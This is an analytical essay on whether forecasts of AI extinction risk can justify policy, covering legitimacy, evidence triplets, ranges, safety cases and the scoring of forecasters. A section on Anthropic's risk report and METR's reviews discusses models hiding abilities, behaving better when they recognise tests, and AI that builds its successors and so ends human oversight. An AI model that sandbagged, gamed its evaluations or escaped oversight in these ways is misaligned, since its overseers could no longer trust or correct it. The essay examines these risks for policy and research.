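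Narayanan and Kapoor see evidence of this in the fight over California's AI safety bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, according to the law review site Jotwell. Some of the bill's opponents were companies protecting their own interests. But in Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many of the scholars who opposed it felt the government was exceeding its authority, because its reasons could not convince anyone who didn't already share certain unstated premises.

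Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a bare number, such as Hubinger's ">10%", does not justify restricting anyone. But many forecasts come with published reasons. Carlsmith gave an argument for each of his six steps, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves praise the Persuasion Tournament for its transparency. An official could defend a policy with those reasons and use the number only to show how strong she finds them. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the reasons are poor. They may be right, but that dispute is about AI rather than the use of probabilities.

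Their principle protects AI developers from other people's controversial beliefs, so it ought to protect everyone else from the developers' beliefs too. Reasonable people can reject the belief that AI is safe enough to leave unrestricted. In the *Washington University Law Review*, Kolt (2024) points out that the organisations that build AI are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm it causes. Others would bear that cost, and most of them never agreed to the risk.

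Governments do act on estimates based on judgement in other areas, even when the stakes are very high. The nuclear risk estimates that Blinken cited helped make the United States reluctant to send Ukraine long-range weapons, though those estimates could not have been derived from past frequencies or physical theory. But the example doesn't answer the point about legitimacy, because withholding weapons from Ukraine did not restrict any American's freedom.

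American limits on exporting advanced chips are a closer comparison, because they do restrict what companies may sell. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor call these limits "a modest intervention" and say reasonable people can disagree about where to draw the line. So they don't think reasonable disagreement alone makes a restriction illegitimate, and how much the restriction burdens people must also matter.

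### Who has to prove what

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor discussed at length why forecasters might overestimate the risk. In a footnote, they acknowledged that forecasters might also underestimate it, but set those reasons aside. They explained that people were using high estimates to justify restrictions, and that whoever wants to restrict freedom has to justify the estimate.

Another reader replied under the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor had also written that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase" existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they could be confident that a policy would raise it. In their 2025 paper, they write more cautiously that limiting who can get powerful AI "might" make catastrophic risks worse, and that the effects of AI policies are uncertain in direction as well as size. This is more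 consistent with the rest of their view, but it weakens their case against restrictions.

The 2025 paper also explains why the direction is uncertain. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help to contain a superintelligence. If AI turns out to be a more ordinary technology, the same policy would concentrate power and leave fewer people able to defend themselves against misuse. Let *p* be the probability that AI becomes a superintelligence that needs containing. If a restriction prevents harm *B* in that case and causes harm *C* otherwise, it does more good than harm when

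*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If *B* is nine times as large as *C*, the restriction is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 10%. An opponent must think that *p* is lower than that or that *B* is smaller compared with *C*, and so is also relying on a judgement about the future of AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor try to avoid this by favouring policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view is right. They suggest early warning systems, whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reporting and more risk research. An official can adopt all of these without a p(doom), and this is the most useful part of their advice. But they also recommend that governments "cautiously" promote open models for now, while admitting that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. That recommendation relies on *p* being low, and they need to justify it as much as their opponents need to justify a ban.

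*Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI, warns that uncertainty tempts governments to delay and that delay has its own risks. LawAI, a legal research group, argues that governments can't wait until very powerful AI exists to build the institutions to govern it, because building them will take years. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to start preparing now, so the dispute over the burden of proof is only about restrictions.

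In their 2026 Knight Institute essay, they replace the one-sided burden with a sliding scale. A policy needs a stronger justification if it responds to harm that hasn't happened yet, if it restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or if it bypasses the normal process of government. They recall that the United States once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

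A sliding scale is much easier to defend, but Narayanan and Kapoor's leaves out how bad the harm would be and whether anyone could undo it. The government was able to lift its controls on encryption, but nobody can recall an open model once thousands of people have downloaded it, or reverse extinction. But Narayanan and Kapoor fear that governments that start restricting AI will keep demanding more power as AI improves, so a restriction may be hard to reverse too.

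### How their views have changed

Kapoor and Narayanan published their essay on the loss-of-control incidents on 14 September 2026, six days after Hubinger's post. They did not respond directly to his 10% estimate, according to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026). But they acknowledged that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are developing and testing a model, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

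These admissions concern AI and the companies that build it, not the reliability of extinction forecasts, but they affect how far anyone should trust Kapoor and Narayanan's own judgement that the risk is low. The two now say that agents might soon make large-scale cyberattacks possible, and that this warrants urgent action although nobody can be certain. They give no probability and rely on recent incidents and what agents can already do, the kind of evidence they say is missing from forecasts of extinction.

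Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want companies to be liable for what their AI agents do, and to invest more in limits, monitoring and human oversight that work even if a system's aims are bad. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to their 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology*, disputes that such controls would be enough without alignment.

Later that month, Narayanan went further in a Substack post, writing that regulators would do better to target AI systems that build their own successors without human involvement than to set limits based on computing power or on the harm a model could do. He doesn't think such systems are close, but he worries that they could end the human oversight that keeps people in control of AI. In 2024, he and Kapoor had told governments to reject restrictions on AI development, and regulating such systems would restrict one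 form of development before it has done any harm. He supports the idea with an argument that others can examine, as his principle of legitimacy requires. But he has no past cases or precise theory to show that people would lose control, so a judgement without either can apparently be good enough to guide regulation.

### The critics of autumn 2026

Hubinger's post brought the argument to a much wider audience. Gold, a software engineer, argued that a stated probability of AI extinction carries false authority because forecasters have nothing like the earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology that epidemiologists could draw on for Covid. Gold also objected that Hubinger graduated only in 2019. This objection is weaker, because a longer career would not have given Hubinger past cases of AI extinction to study. Gold wants people at AI companies to explain how things could go wrong without giving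 a number. Leaving it out would remove the false authority but bring back the vagueness that Heuer and Hickman complained about.

Shendruk called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and wrote that the speaker's reputation takes the place of data. Shendruk also wrote that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing and from who profits from it. The AI Incident Database has collected over 1,600 reports of actual or narrowly avoided harm. In one case, scammers used deepfakes of the Canadian prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. These cases show that present harms deserve attention, but they don't show that talk of extinction distracts people from them.

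Harford has a similar worry about nuclear war, pandemics, financial crises and climate change, which he thinks AI has pushed out of view. He also doubts that swapping p(doom)s is a good way to start a conversation about regulating AI or preventing a catastrophe. This doubt goes beyond Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because it would apply even if the numbers were reliable. He retells the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden's story about a big maker of mainframe computers. Its planners had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, perhaps with perfect accuracy. But they had not thought seriously about whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles, so they could not use the forecast to decide what to build.

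## The case for replacing the single number

Some researchers agree that a single percentage gives an official too little information, but they would replace it with several numbers, a range or a structured argument rather than go back to words like "unlikely". In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes asking experts how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is, how strong the evidence against it is, and how much they don't know.

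### Three answers about one die

Lohn explains the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the other three.

Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Lohn uses Belief to mean the strength of the evidence in favour of an outcome. Your Belief that you will roll a star is 1/6, because you have seen a star on one of the six sides. Plausibility is what remains after you subtract the evidence against. Only the two blank sides count against a star, so its Plausibility is 4/6. If someone asks for a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

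The roll is random, but you could see the hidden sides by turning the die over. If you found exactly one more star, all three answers would become 2/6. Lohn thinks most of our uncertainty about AI catastrophe is like the hidden sides, unlike our uncertainty about cyberattacks, which happen often enough for analysts to collect statistics.

Lohn writes an assessment as three numbers that add up to one: [C, N, I]. C is certainty that the event will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. For the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The three answers follow from them:

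Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

Probability = C / (C + N)

The distinction between ignorance and contrary evidence matters most when the evidence comes from people. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her testimony gives the jury a Belief of 80% in his guilt, but the 20% chance that she is unreliable is not evidence of his innocence, because unreliable witnesses are sometimes right. The triplet is therefore [0.8, 0, 0.2], with 0.8 for guilt, 0 for innocence and 0.2 for ignorance.

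### What 25% can mean

The sceptics whom Karger described put the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.1%, and a more worried group in the same study put it at 25%. Lohn points out that very different states of knowledge can produce the same 25%:

| Triplet | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75) = 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.003) = 25% | 99.7% |

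A forecaster with no ignorance knows the chance of catastrophe and is uncertain only about whether it will happen. One with 99.6% ignorance has hardly any evidence, though what little she has counts three to one against catastrophe. An official who must decide today might treat their forecasts alike. For an official who can wait, the difference matters a lot, because research could move the ignorant forecaster's figure almost anywhere but would barely change the other's.

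The worried group and the sceptics might agree on the case for catastrophe. If the worried group's triplet were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and the sceptics' [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], both would have a Belief of 0.05%, and they would disagree only about the case against. Lohn offers this as a mathematical possibility, but the groups' stated reasons suggest their Beliefs did differ. The worried group was swayed by cases of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, while the sceptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow.

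The formula for probability is the weakest part of the scheme, because it leaves ignorance out. If you had seen only one side of the die and it had a star, your triplet would be [1/6, 0, 5/6] and the formula would give a probability of 100%. If you had seen no sides, the formula would give zero divided by zero, which is undefined. To get a probability from a triplet, you have to decide how to treat the ignorance. If you split it evenly between the two outcomes, the original die example would give 5/12, or about 42%, and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] would give 49.9% instead of 25%.

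### Combining two experts

An official usually hears from more than one expert. Lohn takes two imaginary ones, A and B, who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. Suppose they have no ignorance, so their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Lohn multiplies each part of A's view by each part of B's:

| | B: catastrophe (0.2) | B: no catastrophe (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| A: catastrophe (0.15) | 0.03, agreement | 0.12, conflict |
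| A: no catastrophe (0.85) | 0.17, conflict | 0.68, agreement |

The conflict adds up to 0.29. Dempster's rule discards it and rescales the rest, so the combined figure for catastrophe is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.68), or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which leaves 0.03 on catastrophe, 0.68 on no catastrophe and 0.29 on ignorance. Catastrophe then has a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

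The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed that Dempster's rule can go badly wrong when experts clash. Suppose one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure of concussion, and each allows a 1% chance of a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, so Dempster's rule makes it certain. Yager's rule gives a much more sensible result, with a Belief of 0.01% in the tumour and the remaining 99.99% assigned to ignorance.

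Even without such a clash, 4.2% is strange because it is far below either expert's estimate. Lohn explains that both experts are supplying independent evidence against a catastrophe. But an expert's 15% reflects evidence against a catastrophe only if she started with a higher probability before seeing any evidence. Dempster's rule treats 50% as the neutral starting point, and few people would start there for the end of humanity.

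Suppose instead that both experts started from 1%, which is odds of 1 to 99. A's evidence moved her to odds of 15 to 85, so it multiplied the odds by about 17.5. B's moved him to 20 to 80, which multiplied them by 24.75. If their evidence really is independent, an official should apply both:

1/99 × 17.5 × 24.75 ≈ 4.4

Odds of 4.4 to 1 are a probability of about 81%. The same two forecasts can therefore be very reassuring or very alarming:

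| Where both experts started | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.2% |
| 20% | 15% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 1% | 81% |

A larger panel makes the problem worse. If ten experts each said 20%, Dempster's rule would give a combined probability of about one in a million. But if all ten had started from 1% and reached 20% through independent evidence, combining that evidence would put the probability of catastrophe close to 100%.

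Real experts on AI have mostly read the same papers and talked to each other, so neither extreme is realistic. For experts who are interpreting the same evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a method related to averaging, which combines 15% and 20% into about 17%. An official choosing between these methods has to ask the experts what probability they started from and what each of them knows that the others don't. Lohn's questions about the strength of the evidence would help, but they don't cover the starting probability.

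The results also depend on how an analyst treats the 85% and 80% that the two experts did not assign to catastrophe. If she counts them as ignorance, the combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If she counts them as evidence against catastrophe but considers each expert only 30% reliable, both rules give a Belief of about 8% and a Plausibility of just under 60%. The close agreement between the rules is reassuring, but the analyst had to make up the 30% reliability figure.

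Lohn acknowledges most of this. He says that different rules can give "strange and varied outcomes", which he calls an important shortcoming, and that no rule is always the right one. He also concedes that Belief and Plausibility, like p(doom), try to quantify the unknowable, and that officials should be as sceptical of them as of p(doom). Experts may be worse at estimating Belief and Plausibility than probabilities, because they have had less practice. But it may be easier to judge whether an expert is reliable than whether her claim is true. Lohn's main aim is to communicate risk better rather than to measure it more accurately.

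For that purpose his advice is good and takes little effort to follow. Officials would keep asking for probabilities and also ask how strong the evidence is on each side. I would be more careful with his suggestion that large Plausibility figures may motivate "more aggressive policy action". Plausibility is high for anything that nobody has evidence against, so it might be high even for Narayanan and Kapoor's example of aliens landing. A high figure is a reason to investigate a danger but a weak reason to restrict people.

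### Using a range

An official might give a range, such as 1% to 20%, instead of the triplet. Philosophers call this imprecise probability. A ticket that pays $100 if the event happens is worth $10 to someone whose probability is exactly 10%. Someone with a range of 1% to 20% would buy the ticket only below $1, sell it only above $20, and do neither at prices in between.

An imprecise probability gives an official a range, with no grounds for weighting one end more than the other. She therefore has nothing to average, as she would if she were unsure which of two figures was right but thought them equally likely. In Lohn's die example, the proportion of sides with stars must lie between 1/6 and 4/6, and nothing you have seen favours any value in between. He warns, though, that Belief and Plausibility may no longer be the ends of such a range once an analyst has combined the judgements of conflicting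 experts.

A range of probabilities is useful when one policy does well across the whole range. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. A government can do nothing, pay 10 units for preparations that halve the risk, or pay 60 units to halt AI development and cut the risk by nine tenths. A policy's "regret" is how much worse it does than the best policy available at the same probability.

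| Policy | Expected loss if the risk is 1% | Expected loss if the risk is 20% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 200 | 120 |
| Prepare | 15 | 110 | 30 |
| Halt | 61 | 80 | 51 |

Doing nothing is the best option if the probability of catastrophe is 1%, and halting is best if it is 20%. Preparing is best at neither, but it is always nearly as good as the best option, so an official who doesn't trust any figure within the range has a good reason to choose it.

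Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the research organisation RAND developed a computer-based version of this approach for what they call deep uncertainty, where planners don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works or how likely its outcomes are. They test many plans against a large number of simulated futures and look for the conditions in which each fails. They prefer a plan that does tolerably well in most of the futures to a plan that does best in the most likely one.

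Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend something similar for AGI in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. (Language models wrote most of the text of this RAND report, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.) They compare forecasts of AGI to the scenarios defence planners use. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or another attack like 9/11 even if they think it unlikely, without waiting for everyone to agree on a probability. Sarma and colleagues want governments to prepare in the same way for several possible AI futures, including ones where AGI arrives very soon.

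Planners can't prepare for everything, so Sarma and colleagues tell them to choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging. An alien landing would be consequential and challenging, and planners leave it out only because they judge it too improbable. Scenario planning needs much less precision than a p(doom), but planners still need a rough idea of which dangers are too unlikely to plan for.

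The RAND researchers also want governments to decide in advance what would make them change course. One suggested trigger is AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research, which people could observe within a few years. Claude already "leads" 26% of AI development tasks, according to a list by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that appears in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But "leading" a task may not be the same as automating it, and a government would need to define both terms before relying on the trigger.

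People can also disagree about whether AI has passed a trigger. METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, examined whether Anthropic's models were dangerously speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had also revised its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report, and a trigger protects the public less if the company it is meant to restrain can change it.

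### When the range leaves the choice open

The usual objection to ranges is that they often leave the decision open. In the example above, 1% favours doing nothing and 20% favours a halt. To choose, the official needs a further rule, and different rules lead to different choices. If she wants the smallest possible regret, she should prepare. If she wants to limit the expected loss at the worst end of the range, she should halt, because the expected loss there is 80 from halting and 110 from preparing.

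Both rules also depend on where the range ends. If the official raises the top from 20% to 30%, the largest regret from preparing rises to 70, while the largest regret from a halt stays at 51, so both rules now favour a halt. Critics who thought nobody could justify a p(doom) of 10% can reasonably ask how anyone could justify 20% as the upper limit.

The philosopher Adam Elga illustrated the objection with two bets. In the first, you lose $10 if some event happens and win $15 if it doesn't. In the second, you win $15 if it happens and lose $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both bets is certain to gain $5. But someone whose probability for the event runs from 10% to 80% could turn down the first bet because it loses money on average at 80%, and the second because it loses money on average at 10%. She would then have given up a certain $5. Someone with a single probability wouldn't turn down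 both bets, since at any probability at least one of them makes money on average.

Defenders of ranges can reply that she should consider the bets together. This works if she knows she will be offered both, and governments can often plan policies as a package. It works less well when choices come one at a time, because her decision on the second bet would have to depend on what she did about the first.

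Their better reply is that relying on a single number settles the choice only by hiding how arbitrary the choice is. With the figures above, preparing is best at 12% and halting is best at 13%, and no forecaster of AI catastrophe can distinguish between those probabilities. Carlsmith's estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. If the evidence doesn't settle a choice, an official should say so and defend the choice on other grounds, such as how much risk the public is willing to accept. Sarma and colleagues make the related point that two people who accept the same forecast can reasonably choose different policies because their values and constraints differ.

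I find this reply convincing for public decisions, where officials owe people their reasons. They still need a rule, but they can state it openly and let others argue with it. A range is also less work than it may seem, because an official needs to look closely only at the parts where her choice would change.

Sarma and colleagues have a more practical objection to forecasts, which applies to ranges as much as to single numbers. An official who learns that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether anything she does would change that. They recommend asking forecasters how the future would differ under different policies. In the table above, the assumption that preparations would halve the risk matters as much as the risk itself, and p(doom) doesn't measure that effect.

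### Structured safety arguments

Companies that assess their own models can leave out the headline probability and instead make what engineers call a safety case. They set out a series of claims, give evidence for each, and argue that together the claims show the risk is acceptable.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this for the danger that its models might work against people's intentions in high-stakes settings. Its argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Others concern how far safeguards would limit the harm if a model were misaligned. Anthropic's overall verdict is a word, "low". In February it was "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

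An outsider can check such an argument piece by piece. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report from February, expected the company to revise the public version, and published both its original review and an updated one. A detailed report may also contain facts that a probability would not show. The August report disclosed that for about eleven months, filters meant to stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons had not been running on conversations with contractors.

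But the verdicts are as vague as the words Heuer studied. Readers can tell that Anthropic thinks the risk rose between February and August, but not whether it doubled or went up a hundredfold.

The wording also hides how much the conclusion depends on whether the lines of evidence are independent. Anthropic supports its claim that unnoticed, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" with four further claims, about its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models, and its tests of them. Each claim alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Suppose someone starts at 50% and each line of evidence divides the odds of misalignment by four. If the four are independent, the probability falls to about 0.4%. If they all share the same flaw and amount to a single piece of evidence, it falls only to 20%. Anthropic admits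 one possible shared flaw, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and behave better during them.

METR also reviewed this part of the report, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

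That verdict is more useful than a probability of, say, 1%. In Lohn's terms, it combines low Belief in a catastrophe with a good deal of ignorance. From it, an official can also see what to watch, because a model with greater abilities would remove the main reason for thinking the risk low. However, Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight", and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it didn't remove anything.

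Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the field is too immature for outsiders to certify companies' safety arguments. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that the companies' claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. For example, companies report how their models do on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of their evidence so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions.

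These safety arguments also cover a much shorter period than most forecasts of catastrophe. Anthropic's report covers the models the company had in July 2026, and Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI might suddenly start improving itself much faster. Hubinger could accept that the risk from those models was low and still give a 10% chance of extinction within a decade. A good safety argument can help an official decide whether a company should keep using a particular model, but she still needs some kind of forecast, even if only a wide range, to decide whether to spend ten years preparing for its successors.

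## Whether skill at forecasting extinction can be tested

An official who needs a ten-year forecast will want to know which forecasters to believe. If the forecast is about elections or ceasefires, she can check how each forecaster's past predictions turned out. Forecasts of human extinction are harder to test because nobody would be left to score them if it happened, most of the deadlines are decades away, and rare events provide little evidence of anyone's accuracy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), who are leading researchers on forecasting, acknowledge the problem in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They call forecasting tournaments "misaligned with the goal of producing actionable forecasts of existential risk", because feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies are hard to find.

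### What our survival tells us

A question about extinction can only resolve as "no", so the forecaster who gave the lowest probability always gets the best score. If the true risk this century is 50% and humanity survives, a forecaster who said 0% would get a perfect logarithmic score of 0, while one who correctly said 50% would get −0.69. The logarithmic score penalizes a 0% forecast infinitely if the event happens, but after extinction nobody would be left to apply the penalty.

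Humanity's long survival might seem to show that the risk is low. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that we should be careful with this evidence, because people can only ever look back on a past that their ancestors survived. They imagine a volcanic eruption so large that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it, and suppose that the chance of such an eruption in a given period is 50%. Among the histories that leave survivors, the share containing an eruption is

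(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 9%

Survivors who assumed their own past was typical would therefore underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. If an event would kill everyone, anyone alive to check would find no past instance of it, however high the risk had been. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in history-based estimates of such risks.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), he argues that our conclusions should depend on the evidence we have, not on whether we could have had different evidence. He imagines a man who flips a coin many times to find out how biased it is. The man's dog sometimes barks when it sees heads, but today it stays quiet. The silence suggests that there were few heads, but once the man has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from the silence. Thomas thinks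 someone who has counted past eruptions should treat the absence of a fatal one in the same way.

Unlike a coin flip, a fatal eruption would have left nobody to do the counting. So Thomas adds Jill, a Martian who watches the Earth and would exist whatever happened there. Jill can treat eruptions like coin flips. Jack, who lives on Earth, has the same geological record, and Thomas sees no reason for Jack to draw a different conclusion from it.

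Suppose, for example, that the record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption. Jack wants to know whether eruptions happen in half of all periods or in one out of 11. As before, humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption.

| What Jack learns | Probability at the high rate | Probability at the low rate | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survived all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | Low rate, by 280 to 1 |
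| Given survival, there was one eruption | 39% | 10% | High rate, by about 4 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | Low rate, by 72 to 1 |

Ćirković and colleagues' warning applies to the second row, where the record looks safer than it should because only survivors can read it, but the first row more than offsets this. Jill, who would be there in any case, would also get 72 to 1.

Thomas has the better argument, although he admits that it relies on a disputed view about how to reason when the number of observers depends on what happens. If he is right, our survival so far is strong evidence that natural risks are low. Our species is about 200,000 years old, and if natural causes had given it a 1 in 14,000 chance of extinction every year, its chance of lasting this long would have been less than one in a million.

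Researchers can sometimes avoid the dispute by using evidence from elsewhere. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom did so for cosmic disasters that would destroy whole planets, in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005). If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster struck. The Earth formed fairly late, so they concluded with 95% confidence that the disasters are at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. Researchers can't use this method for AI because nobody has a sample of other planets that built it.

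Whichever side of this argument is right, humanity's survival so far is weak evidence about the risk from AI, because the record is so short. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If AI had posed a 1% risk of extinction every year since then, humanity would have had a 96% chance of surviving, and even at 10% a year the chance would have been 66%. The systems that most worry forecasters don't exist yet, so surviving these years may not be evidence about them at all. Ćirković and colleagues deal mainly with natural risks and note that deep history is seldom informative about dangers that people create.

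### Telling a good forecaster from a cautious one

Forecasters could still be tested on other rare events. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that trying to detect overestimation this way is hopeless. Forecaster F always states the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so F and G give the same answer to 99 questions in 100. F is the better forecaster, but someone who had only their scores would need a very long record to notice.

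When the true probability *p* is below 1%, F's expected advantage on the logarithmic score is

*p* ln(*p* / 0.01) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*) / 0.99)

On the Brier score it is simply (0.01 − *p*)². Averaging over all questions, including the 99% where the advantage is zero, gives

Logarithmic score: 0.01² / 4 ≈ 0.000025 per question

Brier score: 0.01³ / 3 ≈ 0.0000003 per question

Luck easily hides differences this small. A forecaster who rightly gives an event a 30% chance scores well if it doesn't happen and badly if it does, and such swings are thousands of times larger than F's advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each forecaster would have to answer around a hundred million questions for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G with the logarithmic score, and around a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that overestimation of rare events is "simply empirically undetectable".

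These are rough figures, because Narayanan and Kapoor leave out the constants in their formulas and put the variance of a single score (a measure of how much luck moves it) at about 0.1 for both rules. The correct variances are 0.25 for the logarithmic score and 0.039 for the Brier score. If *v* is the variance and *d* is F's average advantage, the number of questions needed is

*N* = 2 × 1.645² × *v* / *d*²

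where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to a 95% chance. That comes to about two billion questions for the logarithmic score and two trillion for the Brier score, so on their own assumptions the case is even stronger than they thought.

But they also assume that F and G answer different questions. A better comparison would give both the same questions. They would then get identical scores on the 99% where they agree, so the luck on those questions would cancel out. The relevant variance would be that of the difference between their scores, which is about 0.000025 for the logarithmic score and 0.000000003 for the Brier score. The factor of 2 would also disappear from the formula, because there would be only one set of questions.

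| Comparison | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different questions, with the constants included | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same questions | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

The figures in the last two rows are slightly too low because the formula assumes that luck follows a bell curve, which is inaccurate when only about five of the 1,100 rare events would happen. An exact calculation for the logarithmic score gives about 1,400 rare questions, or 140,000 questions of all kinds. Even so, the test is about 700 times easier with the logarithmic score than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, and millions of times easier with the Brier score.

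G isn't a bad forecaster. When the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1%, G overstates half of them by less than a factor of two. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about a forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million, and that error is much easier to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives 300 independent events a 1% chance each, and none of them happens. If she were right, the chance of none happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the true probabilities were one in a million, it would be 99.97%. The result favours the lower figure by about 20 to 1, and the test doesn't require a second forecaster for comparison.

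Casting this much doubt on a forecast of *p* takes about 3/*p* questions without a single event. A forecast of 0.1% would take 3,000 questions and one of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000, so the test becomes impractical for very small probabilities. The questions also have to be independent. Three hundred questions about different disasters that AI might cause next year would be a poor test, because most of them would depend on the same few facts about AI.

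An official could identify forecasters who overestimate rare events by asking them several hundred questions about dam failures, coups and bank collapses, and checking whether the events they give a 1% chance happen much less than 1% of the time. Forecasters who do this probably bring the same habit to questions about AI. But whether AI will cause human extinction this century is a single question, and nobody has several hundred others like it. A forecaster could predict dam failures and bank collapses well and still know nothing about how a superintelligence would behave.

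### How people do with small probabilities

Even a good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence that a forecaster's small probabilities are accurate. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) explains that a forecaster can be well calibrated overall and still be unreliable about extreme events. It proposes separately checking forecasts of how often the outcome passes some extreme threshold and of how extreme it is when it does. Forecasters may one day be able to check how well they predict the frequency of AI disasters, but extinction depends mostly on how severe those disasters are.

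Betting markets provide the most data on unlikely events. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites a study of more than 20,000 horse races in which bettors overrated the horses that were least likely to win. Economists call this the favourite–longshot bias. If the bias held generally, it would support Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that people overestimate rare events.

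Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, looked for the bias on Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. They had records of 588 million trades. If a contract's price is a fair estimate of the probability, someone who buys many contracts below 10 cents and keeps them should break even on average. Their results depend on how they group the contracts:

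| How they average | Return on contracts bought below 10 cents | How often they paid out, compared with the price |
|---|---|---|
| Each contract's market counts equally | −6.3% | 0.24 percentage points more often |
| Each dollar counts equally | −19.3% | 0.23 points less often |
| Related markets form one event, and each event counts equally | +4.1% | 0.20 points more often |

The dollar-weighted loss is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −47% to +8%. In the first row, buyers lost money on average even though the contracts paid out slightly more often than their prices implied. This can happen because a half-point error is a small part of a 9-cent price but half of a 1-cent price.

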